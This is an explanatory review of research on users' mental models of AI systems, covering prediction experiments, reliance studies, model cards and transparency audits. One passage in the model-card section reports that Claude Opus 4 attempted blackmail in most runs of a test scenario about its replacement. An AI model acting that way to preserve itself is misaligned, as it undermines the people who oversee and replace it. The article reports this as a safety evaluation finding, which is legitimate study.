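# Teaching users what to expect from AI systems: disclosure, examples, explanations and feedback

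## What it means to expect the right behavior from an AI system

People decide how to use an AI system, or whether to hand a task over to it, based on what they expect it to do. Researchers in human-computer interaction, economics and machine learning study how accurate these expectations are, and whether information, practice or feedback can improve them. In an example from Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a traveler tells an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its user's behalf) to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover. Ellis and Huang use the example to show that instructions can leave out something the user wants, since the traveler wanted to avoid such a layover but never ruled it out. The traveler also failed to predict how the agent would act on the word "cheapest",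 and with a correct prediction would have added a line about layovers or booked the flight by hand.

Something similar has happened with real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), a trading experiment at the AI company Anthropic, agents running on Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Nobody could step in once trading began, and one employee ended up with the exact same snowboard he already owned.

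A misprediction is a user's wrong forecast of what an AI system will output, choose or get right. It can happen even when the system makes no error. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent and were surprised by unannounced emails and file changes. It compares their surprise to that of pilots whose cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected.

Forecasts of this kind come from a mental model, the picture of a system in a user's head. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), describes it as an internal representation that people build through interaction and that their prior knowledge shapes. The proposal gives an example of a harmful mental model, in which a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software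 to skip, and so unintentionally sends sensitive data to an outside company. A mental model can be useful even if it misdescribes or leaves out how the system works internally. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can work a refrigerator's controls without understanding its thermodynamics. Users only need to be able to work out what would happen if the input changed.

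Not everyone uses the term "mental model" this way. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as a user's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries, which leaves out behavior that is neither right nor wrong. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that the concept was fragmented and that methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Two studies of "mental models" may therefore have measured quite different things, so it helps to check what participants in each had to predict.

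Disclosure can correct a user's mental model of an AI system before use, and outcome feedback can correct it afterward. Disclosure is information about a system's behavior that its maker or interface gives to users. It can be a model card (a published document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits), a warning under the text box, a few example outputs, or a plain sentence such as "this agent minimizes price and ignores travel time." Outcome feedback is what users learn from the result of a case. A traveler who opens a booking confirmation learns what the agent chose, and a student who checks an AI's arithmetic against an answer key learns whether it was right. Lessons of either kind may not transfer, meaning that they may not apply to tasks, decisions or models that the teaching didn't cover. A traveler who has learned how an agent handles layovers may still misjudge how it picks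 a hotel.

### Whether the AI will be right, and what it will choose

Some forecasts concern correctness, such as whether the AI will get a trivia question right or translate a sentence properly. These tasks have an answer key, at least in principle, and a forecast is good if the AI succeeds where the user thought it would.

People also forecast what an AI system will choose when no choice is right for everyone. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people how many tokens out of 100 an AI chatbot would give to another participant when it chose on behalf of a human user. The right number depends on how generous the user wants to be, but a forecast can still be checked against what the chatbot gives. He and colleagues paid a bonus for predictions within 10 percent of the chatbot's average. People tend to expect the choice a human would make, and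 because there is no single correct answer, only the AI's actual choices can show them otherwise.

Users who check an AI's answers need different knowledge from users who delegate choices to it. Someone who knows where an AI makes mistakes can check those cases without knowing which wrong answer it will give. Someone who delegates a choice has to predict the choice and compare it with what they want. Two people may both correctly predict that the chatbot will give away half the tokens and still differ on whether to delegate, because they want different outcomes.

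Researchers can bring the two closer by judging an AI system's output against a person's own decisions, so the same output can be right for one person and wrong for another. Ellis and Huang did this with lotteries, scoring each AI agent on the share of a participant's later choices that it guessed correctly.

Most studies concern correctness, and the field's vocabulary reflects that. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. They start from a definition of good use as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. That definition does not apply where no answer is correct. An experiment that teaches people where a model fails at arithmetic gives little reason to think they will be able to predict how it divides money.

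### Prediction, reliance and the final decision

Even with an answer key, it is easy to confuse three results: users predict the system better, they trust or follow it more, or they make better decisions with it. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behavior of acting on an AI's output. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Reliance is appropriate when the output is right. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

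A hypothetical example shows how far the results can diverge. Dana has ten questions to answer. For each one, she first says whether she expects the AI to get it right. She gives the AI the questions she expects it to get right and answers the rest herself. The table shows her predictions and results before and after she reads a product page that praises the system.

| Question | AI's answer | Dana's own answer | Forecast before | Result before | Forecast after | Result after |
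|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | AI right | right | AI right | right |
| 2 | right | right | AI wrong | right | AI right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | AI wrong | wrong | AI right | right |
| 4 | right | right | AI wrong | right | AI wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | AI wrong | right | AI wrong | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | AI wrong | wrong | AI wrong | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | AI right | wrong | AI right | wrong |
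| 8 | wrong | right | AI wrong | right | AI right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | AI wrong | right | AI right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | AI wrong | right | AI wrong | right |

The page makes Dana trust the system much more. She expects it to answer two questions correctly before she reads the page and six afterwards, so she hands over six questions instead of two. Her forecasts don't become more accurate. Four of the ten are right before (questions 1, 8, 9 and 10) and four after (1, 2, 3 and 10), fewer than the five she would average by flipping a coin. Her score falls from seven right answers to six because she gains question 3 but loses 8 and 9, which she used to answer correctly herself.

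Now suppose Dana knew none of the answers. She would get one question right before reading the page and three after it. Her decisions would improve because the AI is better at these questions than she is, even though her forecasts would not improve. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that people have come to understand a system.

Calibration is the agreement between how often a user expects the AI to be right and how often it is. The AI answers 60 percent of the questions correctly. Dana expects 20 percent at first and 60 percent after reading the page, so the gap falls from 40 points to zero. She still cannot tell which questions the AI will get right. It is right on three of the six questions where she now expects success and three of the four where she expects failure. The AI therefore does better where she expects it to fail, which the average does not show. Researchers who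 ask users for percentages can run the same check by testing whether about 70 percent of the answers given a 70 percent chance of being right turn out to be right. A well-calibrated average helps someone who must decide once whether to adopt a system, but it helps much less with case-by-case decisions.

Real participants show a similar gap between how they rate an AI system and how well they do with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. People trusted the AI more when it listed the ingredients it had recognized, but they caught its errors better when it showed photographs of similar meals. Anthropic found that a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a weaker one, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness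 of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant the deal was even-handed. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, so the exact figures may not generalize, but satisfaction was plainly a poor guide to how well the agents had bargained.

### What each kind of study can establish

Which of these outcomes researchers can observe depends on how they run the study. In a document audit, they collect model cards or similar documents and check them against a list of questions, such as whether the card names the intended uses and whether it reports known failures. An audit records what makers published and can cover a great many documents. No users take part, so it cannot show that anyone read a card, let alone made better forecasts because of it. It can show that a card lacks a piece of information, which means users did not learn it there.

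Surveys and interviews can cover experience that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as months of work with a coding agent, but they depend on memory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall an occasion when an agent had not met their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. The researchers then showed participants short written scenarios. No participant had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 81 percent of those who read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Across all 23 types of failure, how often participants mentioned a type unprompted did not correlate with how often they recognized it. Even with reminders, users cannot report a misprediction they never discovered. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones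 they considered hardest to notice.

Prediction tasks measure a user's mental model most directly. Participants see an input and predict what the AI will do, and researchers compare the prediction with the output. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who knows nothing about a competent system can often predict its output by solving the problem themselves, and if the system is right 95 percent of the time, someone who always expects it to succeed will score 95 percent without identifying any of its weaknesses. Researchers therefore usually measure simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's output, both with and without the explanation they want to test.

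Attention is a harder problem, because a prediction task makes people study the AI, whereas at work they study the job in front of them and may barely glance at an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, people trusted and preferred one kind of explanation when predicting the AI and the other kind when making decisions. Popowski and colleagues likewise distinguish predicting an AI from catching its errors or making the best decision with its help.

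Reliance experiments test how people use an AI's advice when making a decision. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided alone, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers need that first answer to distinguish people who switched to correct advice from those who already agreed with it. It is also the basis for two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who began with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. Both measure behavior under realistic pressure to decide, but neither shows what people expected from the AI, since someone may reject bad advice because they are stubborn or because they are well informed. Another limit is that 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants. Seven used a simulated AI, which lets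 researchers choose where the errors occur but leaves open how people would treat a real system.

Some researchers replace the human reader with a language model, which is cheap and fast. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs. An explanation's score is the predicting model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The paper justifies this method on the grounds that simulatability has correlated with people's own ratings of how useful explanations are.

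However, a language model standing in for a human user may predict a system's behavior without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a sorting task and the names of its categories, but no explanations or examples of the target system's behavior. The target was wrong on half the test items, so giving the correct answer every time would have scored 0.5. On several datasets the models scored above 0.7, and adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. When the researchers hid the category names to keep the models from relying on them, the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed the hidden names.

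Direct comparisons of simulated participants with people have had mixed results. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o, by then an old model, with 30 human participants and found that it did not simulate them accurately. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a much larger comparison covering 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant with people. The second figure is a problem for testing disclosures this way, because the open question is often whether a warning or a model card has any effect. Hullman and colleagues accept using simulated participants to choose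 which designs to try. To confirm an effect, they want data from people, either alone or combined with the models' answers using statistical methods that correct for the difference.

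## Prediction experiments: what people get wrong before anyone teaches them

A study by He and colleagues measured how people's forecasts of AI go wrong for choices that have no correct answer. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants made nine choices themselves and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose.

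Two of the nine choices were gambles, and one involved stating how large a payment in 60 days would have to be to match a smaller one in 30 days. Four were dictator games, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the last two, a player's earnings depended on what other participants did.

Participants predicted the chatbot's answers after reading its instructions and learning that it had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user. They also predicted its answer to a tenth problem they had not played, a dictator game with 200 tokens. They earned ten cents for each prediction that was close enough and saw no results along the way. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know which model it was. It had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

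### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

In the dictator game with 100 tokens, people gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 31.68. It gave 48.94. They were right that the AI would be more generous than people, but they missed most of the difference. He and colleagues summarize such errors with a score they call relative prediction accuracy:

relative accuracy = 1 − |P − A| / (|P − A| + |P − H|)

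Here P is the average prediction, A is the AI's average choice and H is the average human choice. A score of 1 means the prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 means it matches the human choice, and 0.5 means it is halfway between them. In this game the prediction was 17.26 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.41 from the human choice, so the score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or about 0.20.

That was the best score in the experiment. The table gives the averages He and colleagues report for all nine problems and a measure of self-projection, which is explained below.

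| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy | Self-projection (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple it | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Wager from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days that match 150 in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
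| Give from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets half | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, percent who cooperate | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

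Relative accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and the upper bounds of the 95 percent confidence intervals were all below 0.5. People expected the AI to choose roughly as people do, an error that He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection.

The score ignores direction, which matters in the first gamble. Participants thought the AI would bet a little more than people, but it bet far less. The formula still gives 0.154, about the same as in problems where participants foresaw part of the difference. Learning that the AI was "cautious" could not have corrected both forecasts, because GPT-4o bet more than people in the second gamble.

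### Expecting the AI to choose as oneself

Predictions also varied with participants' own preferences. Participants who gave more in the dictator games expected the AI to give more, and those who bet more expected it to bet more. He and colleagues call this self-projection and measure it as the slope, ρ, from regressing predictions on participants' own choices. In the 100-token game the slope was 0.347, so a participant who gave ten tokens more than another typically predicted about three and a half tokens more for the AI. All participants were trying to predict the same number, so these differences cannot reflect knowledge of the AI.

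The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the nine problems. They probably understate the effect, because a single choice is a noisy measure of someone's taste. When He and colleagues corrected for that noise in the gambles and dictator games, they got slopes of 0.41 to 0.55.

Participants seem to have attributed their own generosity to the AI, rather than just repeating answers they remembered giving. They had no answer of their own to remember for the 200-token game, yet their gifts in the 100-token game accounted for 18 percent of the variation in their predictions for it, while their bets in the gambles accounted for less than 4 percent.

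He and colleagues combine the two errors in one model of belief:

expected AI choice = H + ρ × (own choice − H) + r × (A − H)

The parameter r is the share of the gap between AI and human choices that people predict. Relative accuracy estimates r as long as the average prediction lies between the average human choice and the average AI choice. A person with correct beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0. For someone who gives ten tokens more than average in the 100-token game, the measured values imply a prediction of 27.27 + 3.47 + 4.42, or about 35 tokens, which is 14 fewer than GPT-4o gave.

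Participants made two separate errors. If they had simply mixed their own choice with the AI's true choice, r and ρ would add up to 1, but the estimated sums lay between 0.28 and 0.60, and every confidence interval was below 1. Someone could therefore learn what the average person gets wrong about an AI and still expect it to choose more like them than it does.

### Predicting people, and predicting other models

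On average, people forecast other people's choices much more accurately than the AI's. In September 2025 He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted what other participants would choose. They projected their own tastes onto people about as much as the first group had onto the AI; the slope for the AI averaged 0.87 times the slope for people. But in the 100-token game they predicted that people would give 23.93 tokens, and people gave 20.13, a miss of less than four tokens compared with 17 for the AI. The two groups differed in age and other respects, so small differences between their results mean little, but this one is large. Participants had a fairly accurate idea of how people choose and applied it to an AI that chose differently.

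How far people's predictions miss depends on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models, none of them recent. In the 100-token game, GPT-4o-mini gave 31.39 tokens, Gemini-1.5-Pro gave 88.86 and Gemini-1.5-Flash gave nothing. The average prediction of 31.68 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini. In a few other problems, predictions were also closer to the choices of the two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, than to people's choices.

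The relative accuracies in the table therefore describe one group of people and one model. If a newer model chose much as people do, anthropomorphic projection would cause little error and would be hard to measure. He and colleagues anticipated this in *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), a preregistration they filed before collecting data. They committed to dropping any problem in which the AI's average was very close to the human average, because the score would then depend mostly on chance. They expect self-projection to persist across models because it doesn't depend on what the AI actually chooses.

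A forecast of what an AI will do also differs from an opinion about what it should do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studied such opinions by asking participants how appropriate each possible division in a dictator game would be if a language model made it for someone, and if a human made it. A user might think an assistant should split the money evenly without expecting it to, so researchers cannot substitute one kind of answer for the other.

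### Why the lack of an experience effect is not a test of feedback

He and colleagues found no sign that frequent users predict AI better, as they should if people learned about it through ordinary use. Among those who used generative AI at least two days a week, predictions of GPT-4o's choices were off by about as much as everyone else's. The difference was 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, when typical errors were around 30 points. Paying subscribers did no better.

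Thirty-three participants copied text from the study's web page, possibly to put the question to a chatbot, and their errors were about 15 percent smaller than other participants' errors. Without them, relative accuracy falls to between 0.05 and 0.17.

Frequent users also projected themselves onto the AI about as much as others did. Their slope was 0.056 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval extends to 0.16 lower, and a typical slope was about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

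These comparisons are weak evidence about whether feedback works. He and colleagues did not assign anyone to use AI more or less, and frequent users may differ from others in ways that affect their forecasts. More importantly, days of use per week is a poor measure of how much feedback someone has received. A person who has a chatbot write emails every day doesn't learn from this how it would divide 100 tokens with a stranger. Participants didn't learn it during the study either, because they saw no answers between predictions. To test feedback, researchers would have to show the AI's choice after each prediction to a randomly selected half of the participants, then compare how well both halves predict its choices in new problems.

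### How a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off

Wrong forecasts matter most when people act on them. He and colleagues analyze this with a mathematical model of delegation. In their example, a charity asks a donor for money. The donor knows how good charities are in general but would have to do research to learn how good this one is. The donor can give a usual amount, do the research and give the ideal amount, or let an AI decide. The loss is the squared difference between the donation and the donor's ideal amount, plus the cost of any research.

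To illustrate their main example with invented numbers, suppose the ideal donation varies around the usual amount with a standard deviation of $10. Always giving the usual amount then gives an average loss of 10², or 100. Suppose also that an AI judges every charity correctly but gives $51 more than the donor would want. The donor foresees only a fifth of this excess (r = 0.2, about the best value in the experiment) and so expects the AI to give $10.20 too much, for a loss of 104. Giving the usual amount looks slightly better, so the donor doesn't use the AI.

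Then the developer improves the AI, which now gives $49 too much. The donor expects it to give $9.80 too much, for a loss of 96, which is less than 100. The donor now delegates whenever research would cost more than 96, and actually loses 49², or 2,401. A donor with correct beliefs would have used neither version.

The harm comes entirely from delegating more. A donor who delegated in the same cases as before could only gain from the improvement. The trap also disappears once the AI gives less than $10 too much, because delegating is then better than giving the usual amount.

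Self-projection can mislead people even when an AI suits the average user perfectly. Suppose the AI always gives what the average donor would want, and one donor would like to give $16 more. With ρ = 0.4, this donor expects the AI's donation to be only $9.60 below their ideal, so they delegate when research is expensive and suffer an actual loss of 256. A donor who would like to give $17 more expects a gap of $10.20, doesn't delegate, and never loses more than 100. The donor with the more unusual taste does better because the gap they expect is large enough to stop them from delegating.

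He and colleagues did not let their participants delegate, and their donors never learn from a bad donation. Other experiments support the assumption that people delegate according to what they expect. Ellis and Huang let participants choose between two AI agents, one that worked from data on their choices and one that worked from a written prompt. 82 percent chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among participants for whom one agent was better, only 56 percent chose it, which is not clearly more than chance. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were more confident in an AI's accuracy delegated more decisions to it about grammar, travel and images. The claim that a better AI can hurt its user is still only a theoretical result.

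Qi and Wang (2026) derive a similar result about competence in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, also without data from people. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among projects that an AI helps with. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger and more capable AI lowers the pair's total output. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from a larger one, but the benefit grows more slowly.

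### Which questions people expect an AI to get right

When questions have known correct answers, people's errors in predicting how a model will do come largely from how they generalize from one answer to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey did not name any model.

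For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change it, so the collection shows how people generalize, but not how often they do. Wrong answers generally changed people's estimates more than right ones did.

Many of the participants' inferences would have been sensible if they had been judging a person. Participants who saw a model keep track of which player held which position on a soccer team became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, solved the soccer puzzle but failed the similar one. It also got an economics calculation right but failed at basic arithmetic.

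Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people's generalizations fit some models better than others. They compared eight models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would believe about each model. When right and wrong answers were weighted equally, these beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers penalized misplaced confidence so heavily that a user should want 99 percent certainty before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

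Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models. A gap of 0.013, from 500 sampled question pairs and estimated beliefs, is weak evidence for that. Their theoretical point is stronger. A model that can do everything a weaker model can may still give its users a larger share of wrong answers, because they use it for questions it can't answer. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. They assume the second can do all of mathematics, so they also give it single-variable calculus, which it gets wrong.

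### Assuming that hard for people means hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such errors because they judge AI as they judge one another, assuming that if it can solve a problem they find hard, it can also solve one they find easy.

Researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

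In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems. Their average estimate was 80 percent, almost exactly right. But they were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. They gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, when its real success rate hardly changed. So even with an accurate average, they did not know where to check the AI's work. A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen human, and this group's estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

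The same assumption affected what people learned from a result. If each solver has a single level of ability, failing an easy problem suggests less ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem suggests more ability than solving an easy one. Participants revised their estimates this way after seeing one of ChatGPT's results, though the pattern was clearer after successes than after failures.

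Dreyfuss and Raux also work out what this implies for a firm that can use AI for easy tasks, hard tasks or both. Suppose people do better on the easy tasks and the AI does better on the hard ones. A firm that tries the AI on hard tasks sees it beat people, concludes that it is more capable than they are, and gives it the easy tasks too. The results on easy tasks are worse, but the firm explains all the results with a single level of ability, and it keeps using the AI for everything if that level still seems higher than the human one. A firm that never tries the AI doesn't learn that avoiding it was a mistake. In this model, a firm that fully equates human difficulty with AI difficulty will never settle on using the AI only for hard tasks, even when that would be best.

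In an August 2024 experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. Participants then decided who should do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if typed, 55 percent of participants made that choice and 34 percent gave the AI all the problems. When it was presented as a "black box" without human features, 73 percent made the best choice and 15 percent gave it all the problems.

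These figures come from 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux think many in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, so for the second sample they labeled the problems as grade school or high school level. Giving everything to the AI also lost fairly few correct answers in this setting. It yields an average of 13.2 out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division and 10.1 for refusing the AI altogether.

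Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by selecting from answers that people have checked. It sometimes picks an answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one, or about the best brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

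The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half of them saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. In that group, 39 percent asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49 percent in the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group used it (about 6 people), compared with 3.3 percent of the second (about 15). These numbers are small, so the link requests are the stronger evidence. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so parents who rejected it over two odd mistakes probably underestimated it.

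### What each error would require of a correction

All of these measurements involve models that are now old. The April 2026 revision of He and colleagues' paper still relies on GPT-4o, and ChatGPT 3.5's record on school mathematics is not evidence of how today's models perform. Ellis and Huang's 2026 result shows that people still misjudge which of two agents will serve them better, but their experiment was not a replication of the earlier ones. The requirements below are inferences from the errors, not findings. Research on debiasing is relevant to whether any correction would last.

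To correct anthropomorphic projection, users would need to know what a particular model does in a given kind of problem. A warning that AI differs from people would not tell them which way to adjust their predictions, and predictions of GPT-4o's choices in the two gambles needed opposite adjustments. Telling users that GPT-4o gives away about half would have corrected most of the error in three of the five dictator games, but the model gave 64 tokens when the recipient got double and 39 when the recipient got half. Users would also need different information for different models, since Gemini-1.5-Flash gave nothing in a game where GPT-4o gave half.

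Correcting self-projection requires a different message, that the AI will make the same choice for a generous user as for a selfish one unless it has been told which it is serving. Researchers would have to check whether predictions still follow people's own preferences after the lesson, because the average prediction could be exactly right even if generous people still overestimated the AI's generosity and selfish people underestimated it.

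To correct errors of generalization, users would need to see where a model's abilities stop, including failures on tasks similar to those it can do. Seeing it solve ten more soccer puzzles would only strengthen their belief that it can solve the eleventh. It is unclear whether people can apply this lesson to other tasks.

People who assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI would need to see how often the AI succeeds on both easy and hard problems. Seeing a single embarrassing failure on an easy problem could make their predictions worse, because they would generalize from it to everything the AI does. The lesson would also have to be true of the model they use. If a newer model does fail mostly where people fail, users who have learned to ignore difficulty will predict its performance less accurately than users who learned nothing.

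## Model cards and warnings: audits, surveys and observed use

AI companies already publish documents that could correct some of the errors people make in prediction experiments. The oldest format is the model card, a page or two on a model's intended uses, training data, test results, ethical issues and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers release one with each model.

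"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. One of its sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labeled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Readers of the card can predict this mistake, which they could not do from an overall accuracy figure.

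System cards came later and cover a whole product, including its safety tests and filters. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long ones with their main models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes most system cards for concentrating on the model and leaving out the parts around it, such as access controls, logging and usage limits. Those parts matter to someone who delegates, because the software around the model, as well as the model itself, determines whether a booking agent can pay for a ticket without asking.

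Some companies also publish statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to the instructions of the business that built the product, then to the user's. A customer can therefore predict that a store's chatbot will follow the store's instructions even when asked to ignore them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and character the company is aiming for and explains why. Both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short, so readers still need test results to know how often a model behaves as intended. Neither document would settle how a model divides money, because an assistant that tries to help its user and be fair to others could justify giving a stranger either half of 100 tokens or none.

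### What a lay reader could predict from a system card

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a model that is now old, but the card is a useful test case because He and colleagues later measured how GPT-4o bets and divides money. The table lists some of the card's contents and what a reader without technical training could predict from each.

| What OpenAI reports | What a lay reader could predict |
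|---|---|
| It trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices | The model will usually refuse to name an unknown speaker in a recording |
| The model did worse on test questions in several African languages than in English | Answers in Hausa or Yoruba will contain more mistakes |
| In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice | This is possible but unlikely, since OpenAI added a filter against it |
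| Risk ratings: medium for persuasion, low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy | Almost nothing about everyday tasks |
| Some early testers wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it | How users may come to feel, but not what the model will output |

The first two items would help someone decide whether to use the model for a particular job. Nothing in the table would have helped the participants in He and colleagues' study make their predictions. OpenAI used the risk ratings to decide whether it could release the model, which is separate from whether a user should rely on it for a task such as a tax return.

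Later model cards include more about how models behave, which can mislead readers in a new way. In its card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reports that the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a fictional scenario in which a newer model was about to replace it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. A reader who remembers only the percentage would expect blackmail in situations where it rarely happens.

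### What audits find in the cards

Many cards contain less than this. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *MetaGAI* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that quality varied a great deal and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Users would need those sections to predict errors. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more downloads. Cards may therefore lead people to use a model more, but downloads don't show whether users have learned how the model behaves.

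*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same imbalance in a smaller audit of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60 percent named uses the model is unsuitable for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that developers wrote mainly about capabilities and reliability, and neglected explainability, fairness and user autonomy.

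Popular models seem to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 of them and found information about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. These cards were unusually long, however, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with 451 for the most-downloaded models as a group. One of the 18 is for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator, whose developers warn that it cannot produce legible text and struggles with arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. These warnings are shorter than most descriptions of a model's architecture, and anyone can use them to predict where the model is likely to fail.

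Other auditors score companies instead of model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment, rated 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

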